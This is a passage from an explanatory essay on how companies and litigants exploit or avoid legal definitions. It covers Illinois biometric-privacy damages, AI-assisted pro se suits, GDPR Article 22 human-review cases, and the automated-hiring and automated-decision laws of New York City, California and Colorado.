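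"Scan of face geometry" has borderline cases. Face recognition software measures features such as the distance between the eyes and turns them into a string of numbers, called a template. Judges have mostly held that the law covers a template made from a photograph, even though it doesn't cover the photograph itself. The exemptions are unclear too. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, revived a suit over an eyewear company's online "virtual try-on" tool. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*, the judges wanted more evidence on whether the exemption for data collected for health care applied. The company will now go through discovery on that question.

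Many BIPA suits involve no unclear definition. They concern employers who had workers clock in with a fingerprint, which the law clearly covers, without getting the signed release it requires. These suits came because of the law's rules on who can sue, for how much, and how many times.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets any "aggrieved" person sue. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent, and his mother sued without alleging that anyone had misused it. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a person is aggrieved once a company violates their rights under the act, and need not show any further harm.

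Damages under BIPA are up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The question of how many times a plaintiff could collect them arose in a dispute over a filing deadline. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to use the company's computers. White Castle argued that any violation had happened at her first scan after the law took effect, so she had sued too late. Cothron answered that every scan was a new violation, which put the recent ones within the deadline, as an opinion on FindLaw recounts.

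In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court agreed with Cothron, by four votes to three, that a company collects a fingerprint every time it scans a finger. The dissenters thought a person loses control of a fingerprint only once. White Castle told the court that 9,500 current and former workers might have claims and that the total could exceed $17 billion, according to Quimbee's *Cothron v. White Castle Systems, Inc*. That is about $1.8 million per worker. The majority acknowledged the risk of "annihilative liability", noted that judges have discretion over damages, and left any remaining concerns to the legislature.

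Legislators responded with an amendment, which the governor signed in August 2024. Under it, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". The amendment did not specify whether it applied to cases already in court. Under Illinois law, changes to remedies generally apply to pending cases, but changes to substantive rights do not. *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity* (Bott, 2026) quotes one judge at the appeal hearing as saying that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change".

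Federal trial judges had all called the BIPA damages amendment substantive, according to Smith Gambrell Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The Seventh Circuit disagreed in *Clay v. Union Pacific* (April 2026) and held that it applies retroactively. The amendment had changed the section on damages but not the section on companies' duties. The plaintiffs could argue that losing almost all of a claim's value is plainly a substantive change. The court reasoned that judges had always been free to award less, so plaintiffs had never been guaranteed a sum for each scan.

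Reginald Clay's claim shows how much depended on the label. He alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, and Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts the damages at $7.5 million if each scan counts separately. If the railroad had a 5% chance of losing and paying the maximum, the claim would cost it $375,000 on average. If Clay could recover only once, for $5,000, the average cost would be $250. The facts, the definition and the chance of losing are the same in both calculations. A firm facing a small claim, as in the plumbing example, pays mostly to avoid the cost of a defense, but here it would pay mostly because of the damages.

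Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* says that plaintiffs' lawyers used *Cothron* to invoke "annihilative damages" and inflate settlement demands, especially as cases neared class certification or trial. This is the defense side's account, but the experts in Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) also expected *Clay* to lower settlements.

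The ruling may not protect every defendant. Federal courts can hear many of these suits only if enough money is at stake, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* points out that smaller damages could put some of them below the minimum. Those suits would belong in Illinois state courts, which are not bound by a federal court's reading of state law. When *Clay* came out, no Illinois appellate court had ruled on whether the amendment applies retroactively.

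A limit of one recovery per person also does little to protect a company with millions of users. Apple faces a class action over face scans in the iPhone's Photos app, and the Seventh Circuit has turned down its appeal against class certification. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) puts the potential damages at $32.5 billion, which is $5,000 each for 6.5 million people, about half the population of Illinois. In August 2026 the same court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against Samsung because the users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data (Law360, *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*).

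### Texas has nearly the same words

Texas also has a biometric law. It covers a "record of hand or face geometry", where the Illinois law covers a "scan", and it also requires companies to tell people and get their consent, though not in writing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times the Illinois maximum.

| Law | Key term | Who can enforce it | Main targets so far |
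|---|---|---|---|
| Federal pen register law | A "device or process" that records addressing information | Prosecutors | Practically no ordinary websites |
| California's copy, until 2026 | Almost the same words | Anyone injured, for $5,000 | Thousands of websites |
| Texas biometric law | "Record of hand or face geometry" | The attorney general | Meta and Google |
| Illinois biometric law | "Scan of hand or face geometry" | Anyone "aggrieved", for $1,000 or $5,000 | Employers of all sizes, and large technology companies |

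Facebook's feature for suggesting whom to tag in a photo led to cases in both Illinois and Texas. Illinois users sued in 2015, and the company settled for $650 million, split among about 1.6 million people. Texas sued in 2022, in the first case under a law that was then more than ten years old, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas a similar sum to settle claims that included biometric data. Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision* mentions the Google settlement.

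The Texas law still had force with enforcement left to officials, but enforcement reached different targets. A Texas restaurant with a fingerprint clock has had little to fear from the law. But Illinois users sued Facebook seven years before Texas did, and Facebook had already shut down its face recognition system by the time Texas acted.

The comparison is limited because Illinois and Texas differ in more than their remedies. BIPA offered the same damages from 2008, yet hardly anyone sued under it for its first seven years, and plaintiffs did not use California's pen register section against websites until 2023. Fixed damages make a term worth exploiting, but someone still has to find a common business practice that fits it and persuade a judge to accept the argument.

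### Suits without lawyers

A single $5,000 claim is rarely worth a lawyer's time unless the lawyer can turn it into a class action or repeat it against many similar businesses, but it may well be worth an evening's work for someone with a chatbot. ZwillGen's *Privacy Lawsuits and Demands* (2026) explains that an existing complaint about a particular tracking tool takes little work to adapt to another website. Law firms are limited by having to find a client to sue each new company. A pro se litigant, someone who sues without a lawyer, doesn't need to find a client and can use AI to adapt the complaint.

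ZwillGen describes a prolific California litigant who visits a site, runs a search, and uses his browser's tools to see which outside companies receive his search. Some of his recent demands come with a complaint ready to file. The firm infers that he uses AI because the demands are so numerous and similar. When a defendant asked a court to restrict his filings, he responded in less than a day with 12 pages of argument, citations and exhibits. He lost an arbitration against Pashion Footwear, but only after both sides had written substantial briefs. The business usually pays most of the fees in an arbitration, so even a claim it defeats can be expensive.

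Court records suggest a wider rise in suits filed without lawyers. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. (Anand Shah is a researcher at MIT, not one of the litigants with that surname.) The share of cases in which someone had no lawyer stayed around 11% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, whose numbers nearly doubled. It was concentrated in kinds of cases where writing the complaint is most of the work, with little growth in patent or securities fraud cases. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share flagged by an AI detector rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

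Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that debt and economic hardship also push people into court without lawyers, and that AI detectors are unreliable, particularly on legal text. The second objection is weaker, because the detector flagged only one of 800 legal complaints from before ChatGPT, though it may well miss AI writing that people have reworked. Hardship surely contributed, but around the Great Recession, filings without lawyers rose by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Georgetown's article puts the rise at 42% from 2008 to 2012. Both figures are well short of a near doubling in three years.

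This data doesn't tie the increase specifically to fixed damages. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports a 69% jump in self-filed suits under the Fair Housing Act, which offers no fixed sum. AI seems to make all kinds of suits easier to start. Fixed damages matter because a claimant knows in advance what to ask for and doesn't have to prove a loss, which is hard to do with a template.

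Most of these plaintiffs lose. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that among complaints filed without a lawyer, those with signs of AI drafting cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed a larger share of them (61.1% against 53.6%). *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports from Shah and Levy's data that people without lawyers win fewer than 1% of their cases but settle more than a fifth, and that the settlement share has grown slightly since AI arrived. Someone hoping for a settlement doesn't need to win. The data also leaves out payments that companies make in response to demand letters before anyone files.

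Judges can restrict the worst repeat filers, as one did with Vivek Shah, who has appealed. But Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who had not appeared before in the cases studied, and orders against repeat filers don't stop them. *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (Mohamed and Curran, 2026) advises businesses to stop paying weak claims just to avoid the cost of answering, because payment invites copies. That is sensible for a company with a legal department, but a bakery that gets one letter bears the whole cost of refusing, while the benefit goes mostly to other bakeries.

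### Why attach fixed damages at all?

A person whose fingerprint is stored in a database without consent has usually lost no money and may never learn whether anyone misused it. A leaked fingerprint can't be replaced. The court in *Rosenbach* relied on this point, reasoning that making people wait for a provable injury would defeat a law meant to prevent one. Without fixed damages per violation, most violations of a privacy law would cost the violator nothing, because few lawyers would take a case worth a few dollars. A company could then rationally ignore the law.

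Public enforcement can't fully replace private suits. Texas took more than a decade to bring its first biometric case, and California's attorney general had never used the pen register law against tracking technology. Officials' priorities also change with elections, so a law that only they can enforce may go unenforced. Georgetown's article reports that by October 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost an estimated 70% of its attorneys.

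These arguments support a fixed sum, but not multiplying it by the number of scans, calls or page views. Scanning the same finger on the same machine 1,500 times does not do 1,500 times as much harm to a worker's privacy. Repeated marketing calls are different because each one interrupts the recipient again.

The case for fixed damages is also stronger when a business can easily comply. An Illinois employer could comply by having each worker read and sign a short form before the first scan, but a California website could not comply with the pen register law if it was read literally. Cothron said White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Illinois law took effect. Damages of a few thousand dollars per worker seem fair for that delay, but $1.8 million per worker does not.

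## "Automated decision": avoiding coverage by placing a person in the process

So far, mostly plaintiffs have exploited vague definitions, by arguing that an old term covers a new product. Companies try to stay outside definitions, and they rarely need a judge to agree with them. Laws on automated decisions make this easy because many apply only when software decides with little or no human help. A company can try to avoid these laws by adding a person to the process, such as a clerk who approves several hundred of an employer's software rankings an hour.

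### "Based solely on automated processing"

The European Union has had a rule on automated decisions since 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. The company must then generally let the person contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

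The word "solely" causes trouble because it is too clear. Read literally, it excludes from Article 22 any decision to which a human contributed. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application, and an employee who sees only the word "declined" presses the button that sends the letter. The bank could argue that because a person took part, the applicant has no right to contest the decision under Article 22, even though the employee had no influence on it.

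European regulators anticipated this. They wrote in guidelines finalized in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines don't bind courts, though, and in practice only the company knows what its reviewers actually do.

Uber drivers ran into that problem in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The company had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said these were human decisions because two members of a risk team had to agree before it closed an account. A trial court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the reviewers' role was much more than purely symbolic. Uber had explained too little about who the reviewers were and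 what they were qualified to judge.

The drivers could not have proved from outside the company that the human review was a formality. They won because the court expected Uber, which had the records, to show that the review was meaningful. Having two reviewers didn't help Uber, and it shouldn't have, since two people can approve a computer's decision without examining it just as one can.

It is harder to say what human review would have been enough. If reviewers agree with the software 98% of the time, they may be rubber-stamping its output, or the software may be very good at spotting fraud. A company could find out by adding files with planted errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Few legal definitions of human review require anything so concrete.

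### When the score is the decision

Adding a person can also work when two companies share the process. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after getting a poor report from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in outline but refused to disclose the weights, which it called a trade secret, and added that the lender had made the decision.

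This left OQ unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but said it had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The EU court said it wanted to prevent companies from circumventing Article 22.

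The ruling makes it much harder for SCHUFA to avoid coverage by pointing to a loan officer's signature, because the decision has already been made by the time the officer signs. But the court did not say how much a lender must rely on the score to draw "strongly" on it. SCHUFA responded that most of its clients consider the score important but not decisive on its own. If a lender gives the score a third of the weight in its own formula, both sides have a reasonable argument. SCHUFA's duties also now depend on how each client uses the score, which SCHUFA may not know.

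In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal keeps the word "solely". It would mainly let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, replaced its version of Article 22 through a 2025 act that treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". "Meaningful" is vaguer than "solely", but it requires a court to consider, as the Amsterdam judges did, what the person actually contributed to the decision.

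### New York's three situations

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (40 divided by 50).

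The statute's definition, which National Law Review reproduces, covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about employment. This is much wider than "solely". A recruiter who reads every résumé with a software score beside it arguably gets substantial assistance, so an employer couldn't avoid coverage by pointing to the recruiter.

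The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then wrote a rule that gave the phrase a narrow meaning. Under the text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer

- relies on its output alone, "with no other factors considered",
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
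- uses its output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 comments that DCWP received in its final consultation, in January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the department to delete the "substantially assist" condition, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition because it narrowed the law's coverage, and DCWP kept it. People who had followed the drafting told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

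Still, there is a reasonable case for the rule. "Substantially assist" has many borderline cases, whereas an employer that reads the three situations can usually tell where it stands. DCWP also closed the most obvious loophole by stating that an employer needs an audit for software that screens résumés at the start of the process, even if people make the final hiring decision. And the law firm Proskauer points out that the final rule broadened the definition of machine learning by dropping a technical condition.

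### Half the weight and still outside

The rule's test is whether the software's score is the most heavily weighted criterion, which is a poor measure of how much the score matters. The examples below use a machine-learning score and invented figures.

| How the employer chooses | Under the city's rule | What the software contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects half the applicants before anyone reads their résumés | Covered | The whole decision for that half |
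| Software score 20%, eight other criteria 10% each | Covered, as the heaviest criterion | A fifth of the total |
| Software score 50%, recruiter's rating 50% | Probably outside, because the two are tied | Half of the total |
| Software score 40%, recruiter's rating 60%, but the recruiter gives everyone 7 out of 10 | Probably outside | The entire ranking |

In the last example, the recruiter's rating adds the same 4.2 points to everybody's total, so the software alone determines who comes first. The employer can still show an inspector a formula in which human judgment has the most weight. The employer doesn't have to be acting in bad faith, because a recruiter with hundreds of files may have little reason to disagree with a score already on the screen.

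The city could reply that the employer uses the score to "overrule" a human whenever the score moves a candidate above someone the recruiter rated equal or higher. The employer would answer that the recruiter gave a rating but never reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to overrule. The text of the rule doesn't settle the point.

An employer can also avoid the law by changing the software. The law covers a technique only if a computer at least partly determines which inputs to use and how much each should count. It doesn't cover a points table that a manager writes by hand, even if the table gives ten points for having attended a particular men's college and a computer adds up every applicant's points. Groves and colleagues note that the law excludes even weights that someone chose in order to discriminate.

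Large organizations receive so many job applications that nominal review is tempting. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, reported in a public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a single year. If a recruiter spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 61,000 hours, or roughly thirty people working full time. At ten seconds each, it would take about 1,000 hours, which one person could complete in six months, and the employer could still truthfully describe the process as human review.

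Another commenter says recruiters already spend ten seconds on a résumé, with or without software. He argues that traditional hiring is full of bias that nobody records, whereas an employer can at least look up a test score afterwards. This is a good objection to any law that treats a human step as protection in itself, and to DCWP's rule, which excuses an employer from measuring bias once a person's opinion weighs as much as the software's.

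### 391 employers

Nobody checks an employer's conclusion that it is outside the law. The law has no register of tools, and an employer doesn't have to tell the city or the applicant that it considers itself exempt. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 391 employers from a pool of recent employers of Cornell University graduates, some large internship providers and others from a pilot study. In October and November 2023, during the law's first months, 155 students looked for audit reports and notices on the employers' websites and on their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might.

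The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer whose recruiter reads every résumé without software may have nothing on its website, and so may an employer that lets software reject most applicants and ignores the law. An applicant, researcher or city official could not tell the two apart from their websites. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for it. Some are innocent, such as having no covered tool or sending the notice by email. Others would be violations, such as commissioning an audit and hiding the result. Because nobody knows how many employers the law covers, nobody can calculate what share of them comply.

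The employers' own replies are the most direct evidence on the definition. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, emailed the employers for the researchers, and 26 answered. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere, which is a way of leaving the law's scope that changes what happens to applicants. On their websites, some employers said that they did not rely "solely" on software. That defense fits Article 22 better than the New York rule, which can also cover a tool that is one criterion among several if it carries the most weight.

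Those 23 replies are suggestive, but they are few, and an employer breaking the law would have given the same answer. Some of the 23 employers may have used no hiring software. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not apply, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Groves and colleagues found similar evidence when they interviewed 16 people in the auditing business in the second half of 2023. Several complained about how much room the definition leaves, and one said it "creates huge loopholes". Another said the first hurdle was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. Auditors earn more when a law covers more employers, so they aren't neutral, but they do hear what employers say in private. Groves and colleagues also point out that, under this definition, two employers can use the same tool from the same vendor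 and reach different conclusions about whether the law covers it.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Nobody has fully investigated these possible violations, and some may involve the same company.

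The city depended on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of them never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* mentions one test caller whom the city told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a perfect phone line would have helped only a little, because an applicant who is never told that software scored her does not know to complain.

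The gap between 17 and one is weaker evidence of avoidance than it seems, because DCWP took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. All of them had at least posted an audit, and may have accepted that the law could apply to them. The Comptroller's staff found possible faults in matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. These faults show that DCWP checked badly, but the lists left out any employer that declared itself exempt and posted nothing.

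### Was it the definition or the enforcement?

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources restricted it to acting on complaints. If its enforcement was as weak as the Comptroller found, employers had little reason to comply however the city defined the term. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying all of that would expect to lose about $5,500 a year, and an audit would probably cost many employers more. Local Law 144 also doesn't let applicants sue over missing audits, so lawyers lack the incentive that $5,000 in damages gave them to sue under California's pen register section.

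Employers may also have stayed silent because publishing is risky. Federal discrimination guidelines treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and a plaintiff could cite a low ratio from a published audit. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the published audits. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the pilot study posted an audit with low ratios and later took it down. The clients who withheld their audits had presumably accepted that the law covered them, so a better definition would not have made them publish.

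Still, the definition probably explains more of the silence than DCWP's defenders would accept, because it also makes enforcement more expensive. An inspector can easily check whether a website has posted an audit. To find out whether the law requires one, the inspector has to learn how much weight a hiring manager gave a score, and the only evidence may be the manager's recollection. If the law covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, as Wright and colleagues recommend, the vendor's contract would almost settle whether an audit was required. They acknowledge that employers would then lose one incentive to rely less on the software. The broader definition would also make employers pay to audit scores that their recruiters ignore. California and Colorado have since written their own tests of how much human involvement is enough to avoid coverage.

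One way to separate the explanations would be to demand hiring records from a random sample of employers that have posted nothing. If weak enforcement is the main cause, the records should show many employers using software as the heaviest criterion without an audit. If the definition is the main cause, most records should show a score that the employer officially treats as one factor among several. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

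That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Published audits were already becoming a little more common. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 by November 2024, though they searched more widely than the Cornell students had. If DCWP now starts requesting records from employers that haven't published audits, the careful ones will have a memo explaining why the recruiter's rating counts for 51%.

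## "Materially influence": how California and Colorado redrew the line

Under New York City's hiring rule, an employer can probably escape an audit by giving the recruiter's opinion the same official weight as the software's score. California and Colorado later wrote different tests. A company's duties in California depend on whether a person really took part in the decision, while in Colorado they depend on how much the software mattered, even if a person made the final choice. Both tests apply from January 1, 2027. Colorado wrote and abandoned an earlier test before adopting this one.

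### Three definitions

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in 2024. It applied to any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job, loan, home or medical treatment. The act defined "substantial factor" more broadly than everyday English does, as any AI-generated factor that assists in the decision and is "capable of altering" the outcome. A score that could have changed the decision therefore counted even if it hadn't.

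California's test comes from regulations that its privacy agency adopted in 2025 under the CCPA, the state's general privacy law. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that "substantially replaces" means a business uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

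The phrase therefore covers less than it seems to. If a lender's software recommends a decision on every loan, and a trained officer studies each file and accepts 95% of the recommendations, the software is still outside California's rules. "Substantially" mainly extends the rules to software whose human reviewer approves its recommendations without real scrutiny.

The third text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, replaced the 2024 act before that act took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14, 2026. It starts with a broad category, software whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, but imposes duties only where the software is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

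| | Colorado 2024 | California | Colorado 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "Substantial factor" | "Replace" or "substantially replace" | "Materially influence" |
| What the software must do | Assist in the decision and be able to alter it | Supply the output for a decision without real human involvement | Be a "non-de minimis factor" and affect the outcome |
| Does a careful human reviewer take the tool outside? | Not by itself | Yes | Not under the act alone, but often under the draft rules |
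| Everyday technology such as databases | Outside, unless it is a substantial factor | Outside, unless it replaces human decision-making | Outside |

The exclusions in the last row differ in an important way. All three texts exclude calculators, firewalls, spell-checkers and similar tools, but the 2024 act and the California regulations withdraw the exclusion if the tool makes the decision. The 2026 act attaches a condition only to spreadsheets, which must require human analysis and not use machine learning. A vendor could therefore describe its product as a candidate "database" that sorts applicants by predicted performance. A judge would probably answer that the sorting is a separate function, but under the 2024 act the parties would not have needed to argue about what a database is.

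Colorado's test reaches more organizations than California's, which applies only to businesses that the CCPA covers and so leaves out most small ones. Colorado sets no minimum size and, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, includes nonprofits.

### What two years of lobbying changed

California's agency first proposed a wider test in its November 2024 draft, which also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. Business groups objected, and the agency dropped the phrase in 2025. Unions and consumer groups had wanted to keep it, because without it a company can avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision.

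In Colorado, Polis signed the 2024 act while urging legislators to change it. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that efforts to revise it spanned two years and three legislative sessions. Meanwhile, legislators postponed the act, and in April 2026 a federal court paused its enforcement after the AI company xAI sued. According to FPF, a privacy think tank, the replacement law incorporates several revisions from a work group Polis convened to address complaints about the act.

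Colorado legislators took the "materially influence" test almost word for word from the AI Policy Working Group's March draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). They also followed the draft in reducing what a covered company has to do. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists risk-management programs, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the requirements that were dropped. A company covered by the new definition mainly has to give notices, keep records and offer people who were turned down a way to correct their data and ask for human review.

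So there is less to gain by avoiding the definition than in 2024. But giving notice still carries a legal risk. Under the Attorney General's draft rules, a rejected applicant would learn the score that counted against her and could use it in a discrimination claim. Fear of such disclosure probably helped keep New York employers quiet too.

Legislators cut the time a company gets to fix a violation from 90 days in the work group's draft to 60, which helps consumers. Other edits helped companies. The draft excluded a "narrow procedural task" only if it did not "contribute to" a consequential decision. The final text excludes it unless it materially influences one or generates a prediction about the person.

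The exclusion for fraud prevention also became broader. The draft did not allow it for most uses of facial recognition, but in the final act that limit applies only to software for complying with economic sanctions. The Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam would probably lose in Colorado on this ground alone, because their cases began with a fraud flag and the act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" no matter how little human reviewers do. Uber could also argue that the act covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship, which it has long denied having with its drivers.

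### Two conditions, both required

The first condition for material influence is that the software's output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trifling one, which sounds like a low bar. The second is that the output "affects the outcome", including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. The act excludes incidental, trivial or clerical uses.

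The second condition is the bigger change from 2024. Suppose a recruiter sees a low score, takes it seriously, and rejects the applicant after a bad interview. Under the 2024 act, it was enough that the score could have altered the outcome. Under the 2026 act, the employer can argue that the applicant would have been rejected because of the interview anyway, so the score did not affect the outcome. Federal judges in the wiretap cases split over much the same question, whether to consider what a vendor can do with a recording or only what it actually does.

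The applicant could argue from the words after "including by" that scoring her is one way of affecting the outcome. But the list more naturally gives examples of how an effect can happen, and someone still has to show the effect. Nobody outside the company can show what a recruiter would have decided without the score. Legislators seem to have seen this problem, because they let the Attorney General write rules on this one definition, including "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators".

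### The Attorney General's two standards

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test and asked the public to choose. They differ mainly in what counts as trivial.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if it has "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact on the outcome", but not just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if other, independent factors "played a significantly larger role". Standard 2 brings back the 2024 act's key phrase, "substantial factor", with nearly the opposite effect, because under that act a factor could be substantial without being large.

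The two standards would give different results for a hypothetical employer that weights the software's score at 20% and the recruiter's rating at 80%.

| | Software score | Recruiter's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 74.0 |
| Ben | 50 | 78 | 72.4 |

The recruiter preferred Ben, but Ana gets the job because of the software. Under Standard 1, the employer owes Ben an explanation, because a factor that changed the result is hardly trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer can argue that the score was de minimis because the recruiter's rating counted four times as much. Ben can respond that Standard 2 also considers whether the other information was consistent with the outcome, and here it favored him. But he would need to know the ratings to make that argument, and an employer that believes it is outside the act doesn't have to tell him anything.

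Both standards sensibly put the burden of proof on the company. The department would presume that software materially influenced a decision if the software scored, ranked or screened the person, the decision-maker saw the output (or saw only what the software let through), and the decision matched the output. The company would then have to prove otherwise. In New York an inspector has to find out how much a hiring manager relied on a score, but in Colorado the employer would have to produce that evidence.

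The standards also differ on what evidence is enough. Standard 1 mentions a decision-maker who never viewed the output, or who recorded an independent judgment before it became available. The second is easy to check from timestamps and hard to fake at scale, and it gives applicants a real independent judgment. But a recruiter who spends two minutes on each of 500 résumés before looking at the scores will need about 17 hours, and many employers buy the software to avoid that work.

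Under Standard 2, the company can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, understood the subject, had authority to decide, and reached a result consistent with that information. This is close to California's test of human involvement, so human review that takes a tool outside California's rules would often take it outside Colorado's too.

Under the act itself, a rejected person may ask for "meaningful human review" after the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by someone who looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Under Standard 2, a somewhat similar review before the decision can mean that the person never gains the right to ask for one afterwards.

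The department chose Standard 2, which appears in the interim draft of October 6, according to Crenshaw's filing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The department held a public hearing on October 26 and must adopt final rules before January 1. By late November it had apparently not published them.

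### Five hundred applications

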